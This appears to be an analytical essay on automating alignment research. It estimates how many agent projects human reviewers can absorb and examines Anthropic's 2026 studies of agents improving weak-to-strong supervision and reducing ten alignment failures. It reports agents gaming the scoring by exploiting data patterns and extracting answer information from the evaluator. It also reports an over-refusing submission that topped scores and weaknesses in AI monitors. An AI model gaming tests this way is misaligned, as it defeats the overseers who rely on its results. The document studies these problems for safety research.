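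If 12 percent of the agents also worked on safety, there would be 3,600 of them. If each finished one project a week, and each project still took 5 hours to review, they would need 900 reviewers working the same 20 review hours a week. Raising the share to a quarter would mean 7,500 agents and 1,875 reviewers, about three times as many people as Transformer estimated were working on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025. The number of agents is a guess based on compute, and many agents surely do small engineering jobs that nobody would spend five hours reviewing. Still, one company already runs enough agents that, if a floor moved more of them to safety research, they would produce more work than a very large team could review.

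### Getting past 400 projects a week

The most dependable way to absorb more agent labor is to add reviewers. Twice as many reviewers can handle twice as many projects if the new ones are as good as the old. But a company would struggle to add them quickly, because the supply of scientists grows slowly, as Goolsbee and Romer described, and people moved from other teams need time to learn the work. The company could instead have its current staff review for 30 hours a week, which would raise the number of projects they can handle to 600. They would then have less time to decide what the agents should work on, and the projects they reviewed might be less useful.

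A lab could also spend less time reviewing each project. At one hour each, the same 100 people get through 2,000 projects a week. Suppose 30 percent of all projects have a serious flaw, and a five-hour review catches 90 percent of the flaws while a one-hour review catches half. The slow reviewers accept 292 projects, of which 12 are flawed. The fast reviewers accept 1,700, of which 300 are flawed. The lab now has five times as many sound results, but about one in six accepted results is wrong, compared with one in 24 before. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the lab uses the results. A wrong result in a list of leads wastes an afternoon, but one in the case for releasing a model could do real damage.

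Better write-ups would make short reviews safer. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents produce about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 full-time readers could read about 100 million words, so an automated overseer would have to compress the agents' output roughly ten-thousandfold before people saw it. This somewhat overstates the problem, since people don't read all of their human colleagues' thoughts either. But people who read only summaries depend on whatever wrote them. If an agent discarded a fifth of its data and the summary doesn't mention it, readers can't learn this from the summary, however long they spend on it. Lermen also expects people to check less and less carefully after the first few rounds turn out fine.

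Reviewers can read a random sample of projects instead of all of them. If they examine 400 of 10,000 projects and find serious flaws in 40, they can say with fair confidence that between 7 and 13 percent of all the projects are seriously flawed. That estimate is good enough when the lab uses the results in bulk, for example as thousands of small repairs to its test environments, but not when one particular result matters, because the reviewers don't know which of the other 9,600 projects are flawed. Sampling is also bad at finding rare problems. If an agent has sabotaged a single project, a sample of 400 has a 4 percent chance of including it.

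On crisp tasks, a lab can use scores to choose which projects people read, instead of choosing at random. If 10,000 agents all try to lower the same error rate, people may need to read only the ten projects with the best scores. The other 9,990 were part of the search, but nobody has to understand them. This is the most favorable case for absorbing a lot of agent labor with few people. However, projects that exploited a fault in the scoring can also end up among the highest scores, so those ten need unusually careful reading.

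AI reviewers could raise the number much further. Suppose they read every project and send only the doubtful 5 percent to people, who still take 5 hours each. The 400 human reviews a week would then cover 8,000 projects. People should spend a fifth of their time rechecking projects that the AI reviewers approved, which would reduce the total to 6,400.

AI can already do some of this checking. CORE-Bench, a test described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, measures whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the test fifteen months later. A lab can therefore leave much of the rerunning to agents. However, reproducing a result doesn't show that the write-up interprets it correctly, and an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the agent whose work it reads.

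Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents shows how far people can delegate review when the question is narrow. An automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' transcripts afterward. According to Mint, it flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a person. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people see about one in every one to two million. But the monitors look for dangerous or unauthorized behavior, and an agent can follow every rule and still misunderstand its own experiment.

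The last option is to wait for α to rise. In the lab with 100 researchers and σ = 0.5, cutting the share of tasks that only people can do from 20 percent to 10 percent would quadruple the ceiling, from 2,500 to 10,000. This could happen soon. Tadepalli links α to the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes with 50 percent success. In the baseline estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that previously only people could do, and the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

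That estimate rests on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and other choices of data and method give figures from 30 to 73 percent. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, so they are almost necessarily crisp. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's more recent review of Anthropic as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If that is true of model training, where a score usually shows whether a change worked, it is probably at least as true of alignment.

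A higher α increases the number of projects reviewed each week only if agents take over reviewing, or enough other work to give people more time for it. If agents take over more of the coding without freeing up that time, they finish more projects, but the 100 people can still read only 400 a week.

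## Nine agents on one measurable alignment problem: Anthropic's April 2026 study

People have the least reviewing to do when a program can score the results. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on an alignment problem of this kind. Nine agents did the research, and a server scored every idea they submitted. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the experiment in full, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is a shorter account for general readers. Anthropic calls the agents "automated alignment researchers", or AARs.

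### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Nobody can test this yet, so researchers study a substitute called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model supervises a larger one. The small model, or teacher, labels a set of examples, getting some wrong, and researchers train the larger model, or student, on those labels. They also train a copy of the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

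*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) defines a score for this, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the larger model reaches 80 percent when it learns from correct labels. A student that only matches its teacher's 60 percent has a PGR of 0, one that reaches 64.6 percent has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4 percent has a PGR of 0.97.

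This turns the vague question of how people could oversee something smarter than themselves into a well-defined task. But the task may be easier than the real problem. The 2023 paper includes the caveat that the student has already learned from a great deal of human writing, so the teacher may only have to bring out abilities the student already has. A system that surpassed humans would have had no examples of superhuman work to learn from. The size of the gap between teacher and student also matters. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) improved a student with 7 billion much less than a teacher of the student's size did.

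### Five days and $18,000

Wen and colleagues used two small public models from the Qwen family, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23.

The researchers then started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had its own isolated computing environment, some helper code and the researchers' versions of the older methods. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to a common store. They could make unlimited submissions to a remote server, which held the correct answers and returned a PGR for each one. The researchers also gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point. For example, one agent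 was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, and another was to change how much weight each training example gets. The agents did the rest themselves, from choosing ideas to analyzing the results.

After five more days and a total of 800 agent-hours, the nine agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97. The whole search cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

This was a loose comparison. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and began with the people's code. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, call it a "bounded human comparison" on a task that a program scores. Still, the extra hours probably don't explain all of the large improvement from 0.23 to 0.97.

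The 0.97 score is probably somewhat too high. Because the agents could submit as often as they liked, they were in effect using the test data to choose their methods, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the score of a method chosen this way is due to luck. Tests on data that wasn't used to choose the method are more informative.

### What carried over

The authors applied two of the agents' methods from the chat task to two other tasks, judging whether math answers were correct and whether computer programs were correct. They adjusted the settings for each task but didn't change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse than its teacher on code. That method relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which are much worse for code.

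The authors also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models, using the company's production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* put this failure in its headline and, like Anthropic's announcement, described the method as the agents' best. The full paper identifies it as a different method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The method that scored 0.97 may never have been tried in production, so the failure is weaker evidence against it than the headline implies, but there is also no evidence that it would work there.

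The method they did try estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example, then corrects the labels using the larger model's leanings. On the production data, those leanings were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues had measured them only by making the model choose between A and B with a single token, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have helped. They also concede that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they started with.

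This is the study's most sobering result for a safety share. The researchers understood what the agents had done and, after excluding some scores, trusted the rest, but the one method they tried in a product made no measurable difference. That single attempt can't show that the other methods would fail, but an auditor counting hours of alignment research would have counted all 800 whether or not the method worked in the product.

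### Nine vague sentences

The researchers ran the experiment again without giving the nine agents different starting points. The agents soon converged on a few ideas, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They progressed more slowly and reached a lower final score, though Anthropic reports that the score was still almost triple the human baseline, which would put it a little below 0.69.

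To measure the convergence, the authors had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, and then computed the entropy of the mix:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i at a given moment. If all nine agents work on the same family, H is 0. If each works on a different one, H is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. Without assigned starting points H fell quickly, and with them it did not collapse.

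Both teams had the shared forum, so agents duplicated each other's attempts even when they could read about them. This makes it less likely that a log of past work would be enough to stop thousands of agents from duplicating each other's work. In terms of Tadepalli's model, λ was lower for the undirected team, and the researchers raised it with nine short instructions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 454*, quotes one of them: "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". A person who knows the field could write nine of these in perhaps an hour.

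That is a remarkably large gain for an hour's work, but it is unclear how far the approach would scale. Someone who can name nine directions might name fifty, but probably not 5,000 that really differ. Agents weren't a good source of directions either. When the researchers had Claude write many specific research ideas in advance, the ideas again clustered around self-training, and many that sounded well-founded failed in practice.

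The comparison also rests on one team of nine under each condition, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Other experiments give mixed support. In *AutoSFT* (2026), a single agent choosing training data tried only one kind of strategy, changing the data mixture, in all 33 rounds. Its developers responded by adding four agents that each studied a different kind of evidence, such as failed cases or earlier attempts, and proposed a change. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a later Anthropic study of ten failures, found no correlation between the diversity of the agents' ideas and their scores. Perhaps diversity matters most when the obvious ideas run out early.

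### How much to tell an agent

The researchers had also tried prescribing a workflow, in which each agent proposed an idea, made a plan, wrote the code, tested it and then ran the full training. Agents with no prescribed steps did better. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, an agent following the fixed sequence went on to the full training anyway, whereas an agent left alone would first check the assumption with a small experiment. Wen and colleagues saw this repeatedly during development but did not test it at full scale.

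If this finding holds generally, it would make absorption easier, since a lab would get more from its agents by spending less time directing them. But some kinds of structure can help. *AutoRL* (2026) compares a general coding agent with a system that divides the work of supervising a training run among specialized agents. Both used the same underlying model and a budget of 273 training steps. The divided system brought a small model to 41.58 percent accuracy on reasoning problems, compared with 32.11 percent for the general agent. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) also argues that agents need better scaffolding, the software and procedures around the model, when the goal is vague and testing ideas is slow and gives noisy results.

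These results are compatible. A fixed order of steps stops an agent from reacting to what it finds, while several agents with different jobs can notice things that one agent would miss. The lab can write either arrangement once and reuse it, so it takes up little of the human time spent on each project.

### What people did

Before the agents started, people chose the problem and built the tests. Wen and colleagues put "substantial effort" into making the tests difficult and hard to game. For example, they checked that a model couldn't pass by remembering its training data. They also balanced right and wrong answers so that the difficulty of a programming question didn't indicate whether an answer was right.

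The agents still found ways around this. Some entries scored well by relying on accidental patterns in the data, and others extracted information about the answers from the scoring process. None of the authors had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only if the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. The authors eventually reserved the mathematics and code tasks for checking methods from the chat task, because the agents had too many ways to solve the mathematics and code tasks without using the teacher. People disqualified the entries that had gamed the score.

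People did more in this research than propose research directions, which Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls their only meaningful role. They also provided the tests, which gave the agents a score to improve, and made the disqualifications, without which some of the best scores would have been worthless.

The paper doesn't report how many hours any of this took. Its authors write that they spend far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would need to think of them, but that could mean anything from ten minutes to several days. The claim is plausible because many of the methods are simple. One, which scores 0.68, trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them. The methods grew more complicated early in the search, but later scores kept rising with hardly any added complexity. No independent group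 appears to have published a replication, though the code and data are public.

The missing hours matter because people have to build new tests fairly often. At a PGR of 0.97, only 3 percent of the gap is left for another 800 agent-hours on the same task to close, so a lab that wants to keep its agents busy has to give them a new problem. The hypothetical developer that owed $800 million of computing under a 10 percent rule could pay for about 44,000 such searches each year. If one person needed a month to choose each problem and build its tests, the developer would need 3,700 people for that work alone, about six times Transformer's estimate for the whole field.

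If each search used a production model and cost a thousand times as much, the same $800 million would pay for 44 searches, and a handful of people could build the tests. The lab could also avoid the step that failed with Sonnet 4, because the results would come from the kind of model it wants to improve. The authors note that some approaches, including reinforcement learning, mostly failed on their small models but might work on stronger ones.

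### From generating ideas to evaluating them

One of Anthropic's two conclusions about the future of the field is that the main bottleneck in alignment research could move from generating ideas to evaluating them. The experiment supports this quite well for the problem it studied. The agents generated ideas easily, even without assigned directions, but the difficulties all involved finding out whether a high score was meaningful.

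But besides running a method on new data, evaluation here requires someone to decide whether weak-to-strong supervision of small models teaches us anything about overseeing much smarter ones, and more agent-hours spent raising the score don't help with that. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as an example of early automation, when people still set the targets and judge whether results will generalize or the agents have merely exploited the metric. Kirgis and colleagues add that an agent can't choose its hypotheses, or decide what evidence would settle a question, by improving a score. Even a lab that could evaluate everything instantly would still need someone to make those decisions.

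The other conclusion is that a large volume of ideas might make up for weak "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the study, similarly argues in *Alignment is not solved* that models could try many things, including ones a person with good taste would skip. Researchers could then filter the findings and have models replicate the most interesting ones many times.

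Suppose, for illustration, that one idea in a hundred is good. Then 300 independent ideas have a 95 percent chance of including at least one good one. If the 300 are thirty versions each of ten ideas, the chance is about 10 percent. Producing more ideas therefore helps only if they differ, and in this experiment people had to supply some of that diversity.

It also needs a good filter. Suppose the scoring passes every good idea and 5 percent of bad ones. Of the 300 ideas, about 3 good ones and 15 bad ones pass, and someone has to tell them apart. With 3,000 ideas, about 30 good ones and 150 bad ones pass, so the discoveries and the reading both increase tenfold. Taste would reduce the reading by keeping out bad ideas before scoring.

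Leike suggests using replication as a filter. Replication removes bad ideas that passed by luck, but it helps much less with ideas that exploit a flaw in the test, because the flaw is still there when the test is repeated. Wen and colleagues saw this on mathematics and code, where methods that relied on accidental patterns also passed tests on data chosen to differ from the training data. They recommend trying the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, which people have to find or build.

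Leike also points out that decisions about taste take up only a very small fraction of research time in his field. That would make the limit less severe but wouldn't remove it. If such decisions were 5 percent of the work and nothing could replace them, Amdahl's law would cap a lab's output at 20 times what its people could do alone. The 5 percent is a guess, and it describes research in which people know their own experiments and don't have to work out what thousands of agents did.

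Anthropic chose this problem partly because solving it might relieve the shortage of evaluators. If the agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many fields, people could use it to train models for fuzzy tasks, such as judging whether a research project is worth doing, even though people's own judgments on such tasks are unreliable. The lab could then hand much of the reviewing to those models. It would be hard to know whether the training had worked, because computing a PGR requires agreed correct labels, which fuzzy tasks lack. According to Leike, Anthropic's team focused its research for much of 2025 on overseeing stronger models on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress.

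## Agents against ten known alignment failures: Anthropic's August 2026 study

Anthropic's next study of automated alignment researchers, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, gave the agents ten problems instead of one. Each problem was a well-known way in which models misbehave, and the agents looked for training methods that would make it rarer. A program could again score the results. The agents made progress on all ten problems, and their best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen. The study is the best evidence so far that a few people can make good use of a lot of agent labor.

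The approach wasn't entirely new. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had described an agent that reduced sycophancy and several other failures with minimal human intervention.

The table shows how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the agents' best method closed on each failure:

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
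| Deception | Under pressure, contradicts what it says when asked neutrally | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people from different demographic groups | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
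| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

### How the agents worked

Each failure had its own team of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, which tried to repair a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters chosen for that failure. Before a team started, four other agents searched the literature and wrote a survey that described known methods in enough detail to repeat them.

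Each agent then repeated the same loop for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving. It read the survey and its teammates' results, chose a method, described it in a short paper and submitted the code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing, and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The score went onto a leaderboard the whole team could see. Most teams tried between 150 and 220 methods.

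The evaluator tested each trained model on three to five public benchmarks for the failure. For each benchmark it calculated

gap closed = (trained model's score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

If a model resists 40 percent of attacks before training and 70 percent afterward, the training has closed half of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product of the shares. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on the third scores 43 percent. If it closes nothing on the third, it scores zero, so an agent couldn't get a good score by ignoring the hardest benchmark.

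The agents could not train the model on benchmark data. They also could not write its training answers themselves or get them from a larger model, because Claude might then have passed on its own good behavior without discovering a method. The evaluator rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, math or following instructions.

### Tests the agents never saw

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark to test whether a method worked beyond the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve on. Chen and colleagues report that the leading method beat the untrained baseline on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. Some of these tests were more demanding than others. The prompt injection test had the model operate tools, which the scored benchmarks did not, while the power seeking test used new games from a benchmark the agents were already working on.

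The researchers then ran separate behavioral audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test to try to provoke the bad behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played this role and also graded the worst behavior in each conversation. The agents' methods outperformed the baseline on almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had trained.

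For the audits and the larger models, the researchers chose whichever of the leading methods had the best held-out score. The audits are a cleaner test than the held-out benchmark because the researchers did not use Petri to select the methods.

These gains carried over more consistently than those of the April study, in which one method made a student worse than its teacher on code and another made no measurable difference in production. In the August study, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent also worked on a production model, trying to reduce all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Opus 4.8 is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on a general index. In about 60 hours, the agent tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 percent of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus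 4.8.

The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples. In its public summary of the study, Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because production training has to address much more than these ten failures. The agent also had the audit's scores to guide its search, so its 65 percent is a result on the test it was optimizing for. Still, it was a weaker model improving a stronger one, and it came within 7 points of what Anthropic released. If that result holds on broader tests, a developer could spend part of a safety share on improving its actual models without needing many people.

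### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

For comparison, the study recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas on seven of the failures. A second expert reviewed each idea, and the study team implemented it and trained the model three times.

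The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents passed the human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Passing it took 14.5 hours on jailbreaks and no time on reward hacking, where every human idea scored zero and the agents' first acceptable method beat them all. An idea scored zero if any benchmark didn't improve or if it failed a capability check, so an idea with a zero could still be useful.

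The people could not see their results and improve their ideas, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. They also point out that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upward. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the best would appear about 8 points better than it is. That could account for much of a narrow win, but the agents' lead on jailbreaks was much larger. They closed 67 percent of the gap, while the best human idea closed 10 percent.

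On deception, the difference between the agents and the humans was smaller than the headline figures suggest. Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent, but the first figure is for the agents' best method, averaged over several runs, and the second is the average of six human ideas. The same summary puts the agents' best method 20 percent above the best human proposal, which means that proposal closed about 68 percent of the gap.

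That proposal and the agents' winning method both train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives when someone asks plainly. The agents added pairs of examples that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting everything. The human author had called many of the proposal's settings "starting values to tune", but under the study's rules nobody could tune them. Much of the agents' advantage on this failure may therefore have come from being able to try again.

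Repeated attempts were also cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour in inference, while the study's human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost $128, and one human idea cost up to $1,200. The $4 excludes the GPU that trains the model, but including it would not change the comparison much. These researchers may not have been the strongest in the field, since those at leading labs have more resources and stronger incentives. A lab with such researchers still has to decide whether to have them propose methods or do work that agents can't.

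### Human directions brought no gain

The study tested this choice more directly by starting 30 new runs from a human idea. The agents had to implement the idea faithfully, then improve it, and could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs on the same failures, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores.

Giving each agent in a team a different human idea didn't help either. On jailbreaks, these teams began with a wider range of methods than teams that shared one idea (1.9 bits of entropy compared with 1.5). The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half all the teams were mostly using one family of methods. The teams without human ideas finished highest, but the differences were small and could be due to chance.

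In the April study, by contrast, nine vague starting points had greatly improved the results. The difference may be that every August team began by surveying methods that people had already published, and 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy used one published technique. Chen and colleagues therefore say that their experiment tests only whether a person needs to choose among human ideas, not whether those ideas help. A good suggestion could still matter a lot on a new problem with little literature.

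For the failures in the study, though, a developer with a safety share could specify the work without having an experienced researcher suggest a method for each team. It would still need someone to define success, and the study shows how much depends on that definition.

When the researchers scored a prompt injection team on a single benchmark, its best method closed 71 percent of the gap. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2 percent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, at −12 percent. The researchers then tried the same kind of scoring on jailbreaks, giving each of three eight-agent teams a different benchmark. The teams proposed 1,188 methods in total. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the winning methods made practically no difference on average on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen. More agents would not have fixed this, but a person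 could have by choosing several different benchmarks at the start.

The rules people set for the agents also matter. In a separate run on sycophancy, the researchers allowed only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, but let the agents create any data they liked. The best method closed 4.5 percent of the gap, compared with 26.4 percent when agents could use any training method. The restricted team had proposed more methods than any other team in that comparison. This is only one run on one failure, but it is a clear case of a lot of extra agent labor failing to make up for a restriction people set at the start.

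### Replacing 40 weeks of reading

The study's agents proposed 1,601 methods. If each took an hour to read, one person working full time would need 40 weeks to read them all. With all ten teams running at once, 50 agents could produce that many in about two days. At $150 an hour, the reading would cost about $240,000, which is at least 25 times the inference cost of ten full runs (at most $9,600).

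Chen and colleagues avoided most of this reading by making the agents' work easier to check automatically. Before training, each agent had to write a "mini-paper" that explained the method, why it should work, where the data came from and how the training would run. The system froze this text before the agent saw any result and later published it unchanged with the score. Like preregistration of scientific studies, this addresses the problem that someone who already knows the result can easily invent a reason to have expected it.

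One AI monitor read the code to check that it followed the rules on training data. Another compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way, or if the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the run. Any change to the code required a new approval, and the evaluator did not score unapproved code. An agent that discarded a fifth of its data, as in the made-up project on false test reports, would have to say so in its paper or risk rejection.

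The leaderboard then showed which methods were worth a person's attention. Someone who read only the top three for each failure would read 30 mini-papers instead of 1,601 and would finish in less than a week.

A score can replace reading only if people trust the benchmark behind it, so the researchers had to vet each candidate benchmark by hand. They inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each to check that the labels were correct, that the benchmark differed from the others for the same failure, and that a bad response showed the failure rather than a confused model. They had also chosen the failures, picked models with enough room to improve, and written the rules.

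The inspections probably took much less time than reading the methods would have. If the ten failures needed 50 benchmarks, with 50 items to inspect in each and two minutes per item, the inspections would have taken about 83 hours, or two working weeks. Inspecting the benchmarks that failed and building the software would add to that total, but none of this work grows with the number of methods the agents try.

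This greatly changes the earlier calculation, in which 100 people with 20 review hours a week could absorb 400 projects. If they spend about 8 hours checking each failure's benchmarks and 3 hours reading the best methods for it, they can handle roughly 180 failures a week. At 160 methods per failure, their agents could try about 29,000 methods a week. The lab would run out of failures with good public benchmarks long before it used up its review hours. It would then have to find new failures and build tests for them, which takes far more than 8 hours per failure. Existing tests also need regular attention, because a benchmark that challenges one model may be too easy for the next.

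### What the scores missed

Instruction-following performance fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Every method still passed the capability check, because the check could only detect drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten. Chen and colleagues explain in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. Anthropic's public summary nevertheless says that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities", which is also what someone who looked only at the leaderboard would conclude.

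The check also covered only math, general knowledge and following instructions. A method could have made the models worse at something else, such as writing code, without anyone noticing.

The leaderboard may also be better for finding methods that work than for finding the best one. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking, scoring them on Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On deception, the original model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Almost all of the improvement in the audits came in the lower half of the ranking. With so few methods audited, the researchers can't tell whether the gains level off, but if they do, the agents spent much of their effort raising leaderboard scores without making the models noticeably safer.

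Another AI monitor read the agents' full transcripts after the runs and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 percent) for cheating. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods that the study reported. These numbers are reassuring, but Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and confirmed the flags, so the monitor could have missed some of the same things as the agents. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, because the model's attempts still tend to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. A developer that relies on monitors instead of human readers would have to keep testing whether the monitors work.

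### When more searching stopped helping

Two longer runs on larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, come closer to what a developer might do to fill a safety share. In each run, twelve agents with eight GPUs apiece spent seven days trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior together. The list differed partly from the main study's and included self-harm and misinformation.

On the larger model, the best acceptable score was 4.2 after two hours, 20.2 after a day and 38.7 on the third day. The agents then made 112 more submissions over 80 hours, and none scored higher. Those 80 hours took 960 agent-hours and 7,680 GPU-hours, and a developer could have counted all of them toward its safety share. On the smaller model, progress continued until 15 hours before the end, though it slowed considerably after the first day.

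The agents could have reached higher scores by making the models refuse more. One submission on the smaller model scored 48.0, more than twice the best accepted score of 21.6, but it refused too many harmless requests. The researchers had foreseen this and set a limit on unnecessary refusals. Without the limit, a less useful model would have topped the leaderboard, and more agents would probably have found more extreme versions.

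Like the April search, this search is too cheap to fill a large share. One of these week-long runs costs about $56,000 if a GPU costs $3 an hour and each agent's inference still costs $4.

### Failures without a benchmark

Chen and colleagues later changed the paper's title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "Reliably" and limits the claim to failures that people already understand well enough to measure. The new abstract also says that the methods "largely" preserve general capability and the human researchers developed "one-shot" methods.

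A change in the introduction matters more for absorption. In the original, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The revised version refers to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance, in place of open-ended human judgment, which is more accurate because fallible people choose the benchmarks before the agents start. The new wording also leaves out the kind of research that worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which people have trouble judging the results at all.

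Anthropic acknowledges that good scores on benchmarks and audits are only proxies for good behavior in real use, and that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Most of the experiments used small models. The Opus test is an exception, but it covered the same ten failures.

Agents of this kind also have nothing to work on until someone discovers a failure and finds a way to measure it. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and they may include the ones that matter most. After incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for those behaviors. Agents can now try to improve the scores on these tests, which they could not do before the incidents showed what to test for. Chen and colleagues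 suggest training a model to predict new failures from earlier ones, and building tools that turn a few examples of a failure into a proper test. If those tools worked, agents could take over some of the work that now limits how many failures a lab can study.

Other failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days. If each trial took three days instead of about an hour, five agents would need three months to try 150 methods. People could easily keep up with the mini-papers, but progress would be slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. A developer could pay for more parallel trials out of its safety share, but each round would still take three days.

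## Agents on open-ended research questions, judged by the questions' authors

Leaderboards can't rank answers to questions that nobody has answered yet. To test agents on such questions, Kirgis and colleagues took two from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions without seeing the papers. The papers' authors then reviewed the two results as they would conference submissions and rejected both.

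One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, bears directly on alignment. Language models tend to have personas, stable patterns of behavior that affect, for example, how readily they cheat during training. The agent had to find out whether a persona can be split into separate traits that researchers can adjust by changing the model's parameters.

The other question, from the University of Toronto, concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables such as patient records. Its accuracy can drop without warning when new data differ from the examples it works from. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops, but not when the data merely look different.

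### Six days and $3,000

Each agent had six days, $3,000 of inference, separate GPU credits, and full web access. It could delegate work to other agents and get reviews of its drafts from another AI and three outside reviewing tools. The questions' authors helped set the budgets but gave no hints. People stepped in to fix a software fault, extend the original five days to six, and ask for a more readable draft.

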